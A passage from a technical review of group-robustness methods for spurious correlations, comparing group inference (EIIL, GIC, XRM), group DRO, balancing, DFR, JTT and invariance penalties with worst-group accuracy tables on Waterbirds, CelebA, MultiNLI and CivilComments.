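| Conditional MMD | 51.4 / 65.1 | 59.8 / 67.5 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 69.2 / 70.8 |
| PGI | 51.1 / 64.3 | 62.5 / 67.3 | 65.6 / 66.0 | 68.6 / 71.0 |

The choice of groups affects accuracy more than the choice of penalty. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, changing the penalty moves accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any column, while switching from EIIL to SCILL adds 8 to 12 points on the digits and 3 to 6 on HANS. With EIIL's groups, no penalty clearly beats ERM's 50.6% on the digits unless the developer has data like the test set.

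Splitting the data into majority and minority groups would not have worked even with better inference. When Chen and colleagues gave IRM the true groups, accuracy on the digits was still 50.7% with ordinary validation data and 63.9% with test-like validation data. SCILL needs its weights, because without them its accuracy with IRM fell to 51.0% and 53.5%, respectively.

The HANS results also depend on knowing the shortcut beforehand. The reference model for that task was biased by design because it used researchers' hand-crafted syntactic features.

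### GIC: comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset with a different mix of groups. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output ŝ serves as a guess of the spurious attribute. Each example's label and guessed attribute then define its group. GIC minimises

H(y, ŝ) − γ KL(P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ)).

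The cross-entropy H is small when ŝ predicts the training labels well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is large when the relation between ŝ and the label differs between the datasets. GIC therefore looks for a feature that predicts the label in training but relates to it differently in the other dataset.

Suppose Z matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of comparison examples, while C matches it in 80% of both. The divergence is 0.37 for a classifier that outputs Z and zero for one that outputs C. With a large enough γ, GIC would choose Z even if C were the better predictor, whereas EIIL fails in that case. GIC can do this because the comparison data act as a second environment.

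When the comparison data have no labels, GIC replaces the label in the divergence with the input's representation. If the representation consists of C and Z, the term is then 0.12 for both features. From unlabelled data, we can see that C and Z are no longer correlated, but not which of them has changed its relation to the label. Han and Zou prove that the new term is a lower bound on the original, but they assume that representations within each inferred group have the same distribution in both datasets. That assumption is false here if ŝ follows C.

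GIC worked almost as well with unlabelled comparison data as with labelled data, probably because ordinary training already favours the shortcut on these benchmarks. It found more than 60% of the true minority examples on every dataset, and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and the coloured digits.

The comparison data may not explain all of this success. Han and Zou note that GIC reduces to ERM-based inference when the training and comparison data have the same group mix. In CelebA the mixes are almost the same, with blond men at about 1% of both, yet GIC clearly beat ERM-based inference there. Their GIC classifier for CelebA was a single layer on a pretrained network that they had not fine-tuned, which may have contributed.

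### Held-out mistakes, clusters and trees

Three other methods look for the minority in a single training set.

XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the training data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes XRM as inferring environments from the confident mistakes each network makes on the other half, with no need for group labels in validation. A fully trained model makes few errors on its own training data, but XRM avoids this shortage because a network cannot have memorised examples it never saw. But if both networks followed C, their mistakes would still be the cases where C is wrong.

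*Let Samples Speak* (December 2025) uses the distances to class centres described earlier. In its theoretical model, the core feature equals the label and the spurious feature has strength B and agrees with the label in a proportion ρ of cases. A minority example lies closer to the wrong class's centre exactly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

The spurious feature must be at least 1.05 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, and at least 1.41 times as strong at 75% agreement. A noisy core feature can make the clusters misleading. In the running example, if Z had less than about 87% of C's strength, the examples closer to the wrong centre would be those where C is wrong.

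The method then averages the centres of the two groups in each class with equal weight, which cancels the spurious feature's influence on the class average. It rescales the features so that examples move toward this average, and retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from both groups. When the rescaling was learned with random groups instead of the inferred ones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.1% to 74.0%, so the inferred groups carried information about the background.

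*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) builds the groups into the network as a tree. After a first round of training, examples that the network classified correctly go to an "easy" branch of their class and the rest to a "hard" branch. The next round trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, for up to three rounds. If the first model gives the label that the attribute indicates in a proportion 1 − ε of cases, minority examples make up

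(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of its errors. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, compared with 5% of the data. If the model followed C in the running example, minority examples would make up only 10% of its errors, the same as their share of the data.

In Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the hard branch that captured 73% of blond men may also have included up to 26% of blond women. The training set has far more blond women than blond men, so men could make up as little as about 15% of that branch.

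The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. GIC's figures come from runs with labelled comparison data and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Validation data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 | With group labels |
| Clusters | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 | Without group labels |
| Tree | 88.0 | 86.1 | – | Without group labels |

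The cluster method learned its rescaling from validation data, and the tree's settings were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy on the groups it inferred. On Waterbirds, both could benefit from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set. The cluster method's lead on CivilComments is hard to attribute to better groups, because the method scored almost ten points above group DRO with the true groups (69.9%). On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the cluster method's worst-group accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO.

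### How wrong groups affect the final model

Suppose the inference stage in the running example puts 80% of minority examples in the minority group, along with a random 10% of majority examples. Z then matches the label in 98% of the inferred majority group and 53% of the inferred minority group. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers Z's overall agreement to 75%, so C becomes the better predictor. If the inference stage instead misplaces 20% of majority examples, Z's agreement after balancing is 83%, and Z is again the better predictor.

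An invariance penalty tolerates such random mistakes better, because Z still varies between the groups and C does not. The variation in Z is smaller, though, so it is harder to detect from limited data. Mistakes that depend on the core feature are more harmful. If the misplaced examples are mainly those where C predicts the wrong label, C also varies between the groups, and the penalty discourages the model from using it.

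Han and Zou compared several ways of using the same inferred groups. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and then CelebA, in percent.

| Second stage | Groups from ERM | Groups from EIIL | Groups from GIC | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6 / 77.2 | 77.2 / 81.7 | 80.2 / 82.1 | 89.9 / 87.2 |
| Subsampling to equal size | 79.4 / 78.5 | 81.9 / 82.8 | 83.5 / 86.1 | – |
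| Upsampling | 83.8 / 81.5 | 81.3 / 84.8 | 84.1 / 87.2 | – |
| Mixup | 82.1 / 80.6 | 85.7 / 84.9 | 86.3 / 89.4 | 89.2 / 89.3 |

Group DRO loses almost ten points on Waterbirds when it uses GIC's groups instead of the true ones. Mixup loses only about three points there and none on CelebA. Han and Zou suggest that the type of mistake GIC makes explains this difference. On CelebA, GIC often classified women with short hair as men. Resampling the supposed blond men therefore adds more blond women, who are already the majority. But when mixup blends a long-haired blond woman with a short-haired one, it can still weaken the association between blond hair and a typically female appearance.

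GIC's results also depend on group labels in the validation data, which Han and Zou used to decide when to stop training the final model. Without this early stopping, worst-group accuracy with Mixup fell from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds, from 89.4% to 86.9% on CelebA and from 72.5% to 67.6% on CivilComments.

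## How do penalties compare with group-robust training?

Group-robust training is the main alternative to an invariance penalty because it can use the same recorded attributes or inferred groups. The results of published comparisons depend heavily on how researchers tuned each method and which labels they used for tuning.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

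minimise over f: max_g E[loss of f | group g].

To train a network this way, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g. The weights add up to 1 and change during training. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from that group, and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
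3. Update the model to reduce the example's loss multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. If η is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, the weights are 27% and 73% after ten updates per group. In real training, the harder group's loss falls as its weight grows, so the shift slows down.

Fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. But neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

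Group DRO stops working when a network memorises its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, it reached 100% training accuracy in every group of CelebA, but its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights raised this to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This makes training focus more on small groups, which overfit most. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

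A conditional penalty on the final predictions has the same weakness. If a network predicts every training label with full confidence, its output is constant within each class and therefore independent of the attribute given the label. The penalty is then zero in training, even if the network relies heavily on the background in new images.

### Equal losses or a low worst loss

Conditional invariance makes losses equal across attribute values within a class, while group DRO only lowers the highest group loss. In the running example, both lead to the core rule because no rule based on C and Z has worst-group accuracy above 80%. The two methods can produce different models when one group is harder than another.

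Suppose half the patients with a disease have sharp scans and half have blurred ones. A developer can choose between a model that uses the texture and outline of the tissue and one that uses only the outline. Texture helps with both kinds of scan, but more with sharp ones.

| Model | Error on sharp scans | Error on blurred scans | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and outline | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
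| Outline only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO chooses the model with texture because its worst error is lower. Adding a penalty of λ times the difference in error gives that model a total of 12.5 + 15λ and the outline-only model a total of 25. When λ exceeds 0.83, the penalty favours the outline-only model, which is worse for every patient. The model with texture would still be more accurate if all future scans were blurred, so the outline-only model's stability does not make up for its higher error.

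With conditional invariance, predicted probabilities that were correct in training stay correct when the correlation between the attribute and the label changes. Group DRO does not guarantee this, because a model trained this way may still depend on the attribute.

Group DRO also compares groups in different classes, so it can raise worst-group accuracy by making the model predict a class it had predicted too rarely, without reducing the model's reliance on the attribute.

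### Balanced sampling, DFR and JTT

Group-balanced sampling draws the same number of examples from each group. Like the reweighting described earlier, this removes the association between the label and the attribute. A developer can either draw minority examples more often or discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. Discarding examples, called subsampling, leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds.

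Oversampling minority examples and subsampling the majority behave differently in long training. A linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly eventually settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving those examples different positive weights does not move this boundary, but removing examples can. Oversampling therefore needs strong regularisation or early stopping, while subsampling depends on them much less.

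Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains a network by ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on held-out data with balanced groups. If the frozen network already represents both the core feature C and the spurious attribute Z but gives C too little weight, retraining shifts weight from Z to C. If the network never learned C, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

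JTT repeats the examples that its first model got wrong, but a developer has to choose how many copies to include. In the running example, a first model that follows Z is wrong on 10% of examples, and including nine copies of each makes Z uninformative. C predicts the label better than Z or its opposite if the number of copies is between about 2.3 and 36. With 50 copies, the opposite of Z would match the label in 85% of the enlarged training set, so the second model would learn the shortcut in reverse. Without group labels, a developer cannot directly tell whether the number is too low or too high.

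### Simple balancing as a baseline

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether the more elaborate methods improve on balancing. For each method on each of the four main datasets, they trained models with 50 random combinations of settings, five times each, and chose the best combination by worst-group validation accuracy.

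Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for group DRO and 78.8% for group subsampling. Among methods that don't use group labels in training, class-balanced sampling reached 76.2%, ahead of JTT at 74.1% and ERM at 73.5%. Group subsampling was the fastest method, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT.

Nearly all of group DRO's lead over subsampling comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and subsampling scored 68.9%. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap on this dataset between group DRO (77.7%) and sampling all groups equally often (64.8%), so the result does not depend on one lab's settings. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too weak to justify full balancing. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words. Subsampling discards about 96% of the data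 to make those words uninformative, while group DRO can adjust its weights more gradually.

Balancing classes does not always help. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded examples until the classes were equally large, average worst-group accuracy fell to 69.6%, lower than with ERM. Discarding examples by class alone can remove many of the few minority examples.

### Results by level of supervision

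*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method that uses no group labels at any stage. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes D2CP, which infers the spurious attribute and then trains with group DRO.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The rows with five runs come from Idrissi and colleagues, and the D2CP row comes from its own paper. The other rows come from the comparison by Ye and colleagues. That comparison includes BAM, which trains a deliberately biased model and then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. ResNet-50 is an older image network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. All the text results use BERT. A dash means the comparison gives no value.

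| Method | Image network | Use of group labels | Runs | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | Training and validation | 5 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| Group subsampling | ResNet-50 | Training and validation | 5 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | Validation, including last-layer training | – | 92.9 ± 0.9 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 81.8 ± 1.6 |
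| ERM | ResNet-50 | Validation | 5 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Class-balanced sampling | ResNet-50 | Validation | 5 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | Validation | 5 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| D2CP | ViT-B/16 | Validation | 3 | 90.8 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.3 | – | – |
| BAM | ResNet-50 | None | – | 89.1 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 3.3 | 70.8 ± 1.5 | 79.3 ± 2.7 |
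| Evidential alignment | ResNet-50 | None | 3 | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 1.2 | 80.2 ± 0.9 |

Yi and colleagues' penalty that uses recorded attributes beats the group DRO results in this table on all four datasets, but by more than two points only on CelebA. Whether their label-free penalty beats JTT depends on whose JTT results one uses. It beats the table's JTT results on every dataset except Waterbirds, but falls short on all four of the higher JTT results that Ye and colleagues list (86.7%, 81.1%, 72.6% and 69.3%).

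The CivilComments column is especially hard to compare between papers. Ye and colleagues count only four groups, based on whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, while *WILDS* uses 16. Combining identities can hide low accuracy on comments that mention one of them.

### How evidential alignment works

Evidential alignment keeps an ERM network frozen and trains only its last layer, in two stages. In the first stage, the layer outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The model's uncertainty about an example is

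u = K / (K + Σ_k e_k),

which is 1 if there is no evidence and falls as the evidence grows. The second stage retrains the layer with equally many examples from each class and a penalty for moving far from the first stage's solution. Examples that the first stage classified correctly have a weight of 1, and its mistakes have a weight of u.

Ye and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to uncertain mistakes. But u cannot exceed 1, so their formula never gives a mistake more weight than a correct prediction. The improvement must come at least partly from other parts of the method.

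Class balancing is a likely reason that evidential alignment scores within a point of DFR on Waterbirds. Both of its stages train on half of the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, so drawing equal numbers of each kind of bird also balances the groups. DFR balances them using group labels. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of blond people are men, so balancing the classes does not balance the groups, and evidential alignment is 3.9 points behind DFR. But it beats DFR by 3.7 points on MultiNLI without a balanced validation set, so class balancing cannot explain all of its results.

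The amount of held-out data also matters. When Ye and colleagues trained on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set instead of half, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 83.0%.

### How D2CP combines the two approaches

D2CP trains an image generator that represents each picture as a set of separate concepts. It then trains a simple classifier on these concepts and assumes that the concepts with the strongest influence on the classifier's most confident predictions are spurious. Like other methods that infer groups, it would treat the core feature as spurious if the simple classifier relied on it.

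The main model has two branches, one for the label and one for the inferred attribute. D2CP removes from each branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses, whereas a penalty would only discourage the model from using them. For Waterbirds, the removal should take information about the background out of the features used to identify the bird. Both branches train with group DRO, using the inferred groups and a second set of groups from XRM.

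With both sets of groups, adding the two-branch design raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 91.8% on CelebA. This suggests that removing information about the attribute can improve group DRO. But without XRM's groups, adding the design lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 83.3%, so the benefit depends on the rest of the method.

Zhao, He and colleagues call D2CP group-unsupervised, although they choose each final model by worst-group validation accuracy. They also took most of the competing results from earlier papers, so their table compares a vision transformer with methods that used other networks. In their own test, the uncorrected transformer reached 75.0% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on CelebA. Ye and colleagues found that changing only the pretraining data raised a vision transformer's ERM result on Waterbirds from 49.4% to 69.9%.

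### Why a lead of one or two points means little

Published results for group DRO on Waterbirds differ by more than most of the leads reported for new methods over it. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%, Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.1%, and the D2CP paper lists 86.5%. Creager and colleagues measured 84.6%, and the main table in the SCER paper lists 78.6%. Yi and colleagues found that their penalty beat group DRO by as little as 0.8 points, and DISCO's lead was at most 2.0 points.

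Tuning explains part of this variation. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 72.6% in the JTT paper but 85.5% in the runs of Idrissi and colleagues. On CelebA, it is 47.2% and 79.7%. Most of JTT's original gain on Waterbirds disappears against the higher baseline, and on CelebA, JTT does worse than ERM in the Idrissi group's runs. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but copy the ERM baseline can therefore report a large gain that comes mostly from tuning.

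Small test groups add uncertainty. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men. If a model classifies 90% of them correctly, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 2.2 points. Retraining with new random seeds does not reduce this error because every run is tested on the same photographs. D2CP's lead of 0.7 points over the next best method without recorded groups amounts to little more than one extra blond man classified correctly. Two models tested on the same photographs often make the same mistakes, so the error in the difference between them can be smaller, but showing this would require comparing their predictions image by image.

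The problem may be worse for the chest X-rays in CheXpert. Ye and colleagues list 54 test images without a medical finding and divide the patients into six groups by race and sex. That is an average of nine such images per group, so one image would change a typical group's accuracy by 11 points. Evidential alignment leads DFR by 0.9 points on this dataset.

Some of the Waterbirds labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Correcting the labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. With the original labels, a model that classified every bird correctly would lose accuracy because its predictions for those three species would be counted as errors.

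### Without group labels in validation

The choice of settings can matter more than the training method. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison but selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the four main datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
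|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM with group labels only in validation scores higher (73.5%) than group DRO with group labels only in training (65.6%). JTT scores lower than ERM when neither has group labels. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples by group should therefore probably use them to choose settings, or to retrain the last layer as DFR does.

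Group subsampling loses the least accuracy, partly because it depends less on regularisation and early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, its accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group-balanced sampling.

Evidential alignment instead uses worst-class accuracy, which did well as a criterion in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. It has the best results on MultiNLI and CivilComments of the methods compared above that use no group labels at any stage.

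A model can also be corrected after training. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) divides a frozen network's internal activity into concepts. It then uses the network's mistakes on held-out images to find concepts that the network would need to add to recognise a missed bird, or remove to correct a false identification. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining or group labels.

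But Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold for suppressing a concept after checking which scores corresponded to the known shortcuts, which were backgrounds in Waterbirds and colours in the digits. On CelebA, the concepts they found were only weakly correlated with gender, so the improvement there may come from changing other features that affect the prediction of blond hair.

### When examples within a group change

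Like conditional invariance, group DRO assumes that the examples within each group stay similar between training and test. This is often unrealistic for small groups such as waterbirds on land, because a few dozen training images cannot represent the whole group.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this by changing only the smallest group between training and test in three datasets. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training but all wear glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In the coloured digits, the minority images are upright in training and rotated 90 degrees in the test.

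Its own method extends group DRO to account for changes within groups. For each training example, it moves the network's representation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses this higher loss to update the group weights and the model. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so in Waterbirds it is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

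The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, before and after the change. The original Waterbirds figures use the corrected labels. The version of DFR used here retrains the model's last layer on training data.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 | 94.1 → 91.7 | 89.3 → 59.8 |
| DFR | 59.8 → 28.0 | – | 80.7 → 50.3 |
| Group DRO with changes within groups | 73.6 → 71.8 | 95.1 → 93.7 | 90.4 → 72.1 |

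The extension helps most on CelebA, where it scores 12.3 points higher than group DRO but still loses 18 points. Group DRO loses almost 30 points there, far more than the differences between leading methods on the standard test. The drop on Waterbirds is small, so the size of the loss depends on how the group changes.

These experiments do not include an invariance penalty. A penalty that makes the model ignore gender would not teach it to recognise blond hair on men with glasses, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to do better than group DRO here.

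### What the benchmarks measure

The best method on one of these benchmarks is often poor on another. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling has the highest accuracy on Waterbirds but is nine points behind group DRO on MultiNLI. JTT beats ERM by 6.5 points on CivilComments but trails it by 4.1 points on CelebA.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examine this disagreement in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They define three requirements that a benchmark should meet and conclude that some established benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well a method works. They also find that several methods are not robust enough for widespread use. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms and similarly found that existing algorithms help with some kinds of shift but not others.

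Idrissi and colleagues question whether the four main datasets represent a real problem. Subsampling does well on Waterbirds with 224 training images, which suggests either that the task is too easy or that other methods make poor use of the data it discards. Average performance on such datasets is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a task where the core feature is hard to learn.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. Balancing would be a sensible starting point for a strong shortcut that covers most of the data, as in Waterbirds, while group DRO has the better record for a weak one that affects few examples, as in MultiNLI. But a developer without group labels may not know which case applies, because judging similarity requires some idea of what the shortcut is and how common it is.

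## Does a penalty erase the attribute, and what useful information does it cost?

Most benchmarks report worst-group accuracy, but a model can score well on it while its predictions still depend on the attribute or its representation still encodes it. Papers often conflate three claims, any of which can be true while another is false: that the predictions don't depend on the attribute, that the representation no longer encodes it, and that accuracy is high in every group.

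### Three claims and their tests

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The prediction ignores the attribute | Edit the attribute in each input and measure how much the prediction changes |
| The representation does not encode the attribute | Freeze the network and train a probe, a second classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation |
| Accuracy is high in every group | Measure accuracy separately in each group |

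All three tests need someone to have named the attribute, so a developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot run any of them.

The next table shows the test results for the running example, with the four groups made equally common for the probe. The switching model, introduced earlier, follows one core feature when Z = 1 and another when Z = 0.

| Model | Predictions that change when Z changes | Probe accuracy for Z | Worst-group accuracy |
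|---|---|---|---|
| Stores C and Z, predicts from C | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Stores only C, predicts from C | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Switches between two core features | 32% | 100% | 80% |
| Stores nothing, always gives the same answer | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The probe needs balanced groups because, in the original training data, a probe that sees only C would predict Z with 74% accuracy, like the earlier adversary. A network could lower that accuracy to 50% only by discarding C, so high probe accuracy on unbalanced data does not prove that a penalty has failed.

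Edit tests and group accuracy can disagree on real data too. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) trained models to classify the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the spurious attribute. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the race-related wording and measured the change in predicted probability. One baseline, which added edited tweets to the training data, had the best accuracy averaged over the groups where race agreed and disagreed with the label, but its predictions changed more under the edits than ERM's did. The edit test is also imperfect, because a language model may alter more than the wording it was asked to change.

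### What group-robust training leaves in the representation

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested whether a network that does well in every group would still do well if someone replaced its last layer. They also added a conditional penalty that pulls together the average representations of the two attribute values within each class:

(1/K) Σ_y ‖μ(y, 1) − μ(y, 0)‖² / d.

Here μ(y, z) is the mean representation of a group, K is the number of classes and d is the number of dimensions. With features coded as −1 and 1, the penalty is 2 when the representation consists of C and Z, and 0 when it consists of C alone. Computing the penalty requires the recorded attribute of every training example.

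BiasFlow also includes a diagnostic that compares the direction separating the classes with the direction separating the attribute values. With two classes, it is the squared cosine of the angle between these directions. The result is hard to interpret because the attribute values also differ in their mix of classes. In the running example, it is 0.96 for the representation with C and Z but 1 for the one with C alone, so the representation without Z looks worse. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't treat the diagnostic as a measure of reliance. A version that compares means within classes avoids the problem, but it is almost identical to the penalty, so a low value mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty.

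Their more informative tests use frozen networks trained on CelebA. In one, they trained a new last layer on the original, biased training data, and in the other, a linear probe for gender on the validation data. The table gives percentages without and then with the penalty, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer | Gender probe |
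|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9 → 54.6 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 93.2 → 80.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7 → 61.7 | 44.8 → 60.0 | 90.6 → 61.4 |
| JTT | 81.1 → 82.2 | 36.5 → 42.2 | 93.4 → 86.6 |
| DFR | 80.6 → 81.9 | 42.2 → 44.4 | 91.9 → 67.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 → 88.0 | 40.7 → 64.1 | 92.5 → 72.2 |

Without the penalty, group DRO has twice the worst-group accuracy of ERM, but this advantage disappears when a new last layer is trained on biased data. Gender can also be predicted from group DRO's representation almost as well as from ERM's. This shows that gender was available to a later last layer, but not that group DRO's original last layer used it.

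The penalty made it harder for the probe to recover gender but rarely removed the information entirely. About 61% of the faces in CelebA's test set are women, so always guessing "woman" would be right about 61% of the time, and only the result for Learning from Failure is that low. Even when the features have the same mean for men and women, they can differ in other ways, such as in their spread.

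Probe accuracy is also a poor predictor of performance after retraining. With the penalty, gender is harder to recover from DFR's network than from group DRO's, yet DFR's new last layer scores 20 points lower on the worst group. Some of these failures may have little to do with gender. Blond hair is uncommon in CelebA, so a new layer trained on the original data may predict it too rarely. When Deng and colleagues trained the new layer on balanced groups, worst-group accuracy was roughly 79% to 84% across the networks, so the networks still contained the information needed to recognise blond hair.

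### When leftover encoding matters

A stored attribute does not harm predictions as long as the last layer ignores it and nobody changes that layer. DFR depends on this.

The risk comes with later training. If a hospital retrains the last layer of a purchased model on its own records, and the shortcut also predicts the disease in those records, the new layer can pick up the shortcut again. The penalty gives some protection in this case, as the rise from 40.7% to 64.1% for group DRO shows.

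Earlier training with the penalty protects the model much less when the whole network keeps learning. Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training on the biased data for 30 passes without the penalty. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% when the earlier training had not included the penalty, and from 88.0% to 44.4% when it had. DFR kept more of its accuracy after earlier training with the penalty (63.5%, compared with 43.7% without it), but the spread over three runs was 12.7 points. A developer who plans further training should therefore keep the penalty on and retest the model afterwards.

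When the network was reused for a different task, recognising smiles, with a new last layer, the penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered JTT's from 71.3% to 68.0%.

### What the penalty removes along with the attribute

Features that correlate with gender in photographs, such as makeup, also became harder to recover. The table gives the percentage accuracy of separate probes on the group DRO network.

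| Facial attribute | Correlation with gender (absolute) | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | 0.01 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 77.6 | 68.7 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 85.5 | 70.2 |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4 | 67.8 |
| Gender | 1.00 | 92.5 | 72.2 |

The probe lost slightly more accuracy on lipstick than on gender. Its accuracy on narrow eyes stayed at about 85% for every network, but this is weak evidence that the networks kept that information, because always guessing the more common answer would score about the same. Accuracy also fell on some attributes with little relation to gender, such as black hair, where it dropped by almost ten points with DFR.

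The penalty need not hurt performance on the original task. Deng and colleagues report that average accuracy stayed within about two points in their main comparisons. The loss was smallest for an attribute with no other use. They added a watermark to half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The penalty raised accuracy under a watermark shift from 52.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.0%. Removing gender from a representation, unlike removing a watermark, would almost certainly also remove some useful information about lipstick.

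### Penalties on weights

A developer without attribute labels might hope to weaken the shortcut with a general-purpose regulariser, which penalises the size of a model's weights. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, AISTATS 2025) tests this approach. These regularisers don't measure whether the output depends on an attribute given the label, so the results don't directly test conditional penalties.

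The model is a linear layer over features of three kinds: known concepts, which experts have identified as causes of the label; unknown causes, which a pretrained network extracts; and shortcuts, which the network extracts along with them. Nobody has told the model which extracted features are shortcuts. With w_j as the weight on feature j, the five penalties are:

- L1, the sum of |w_j| over the extracted features.
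- L2, the sum of w_j² over the extracted features.
- EYE, which equals A + √(A² + B²), where A is the L1 penalty and B² is the sum of squared weights on the known concepts.
- Causal regularisation, the sum of w_j²/p_j, where p_j is the estimated probability that the feature causes the label.
- Causal-effect regularisation, the sum of w_j²/|t_j|, where t_j is the feature's estimated effect on the label.

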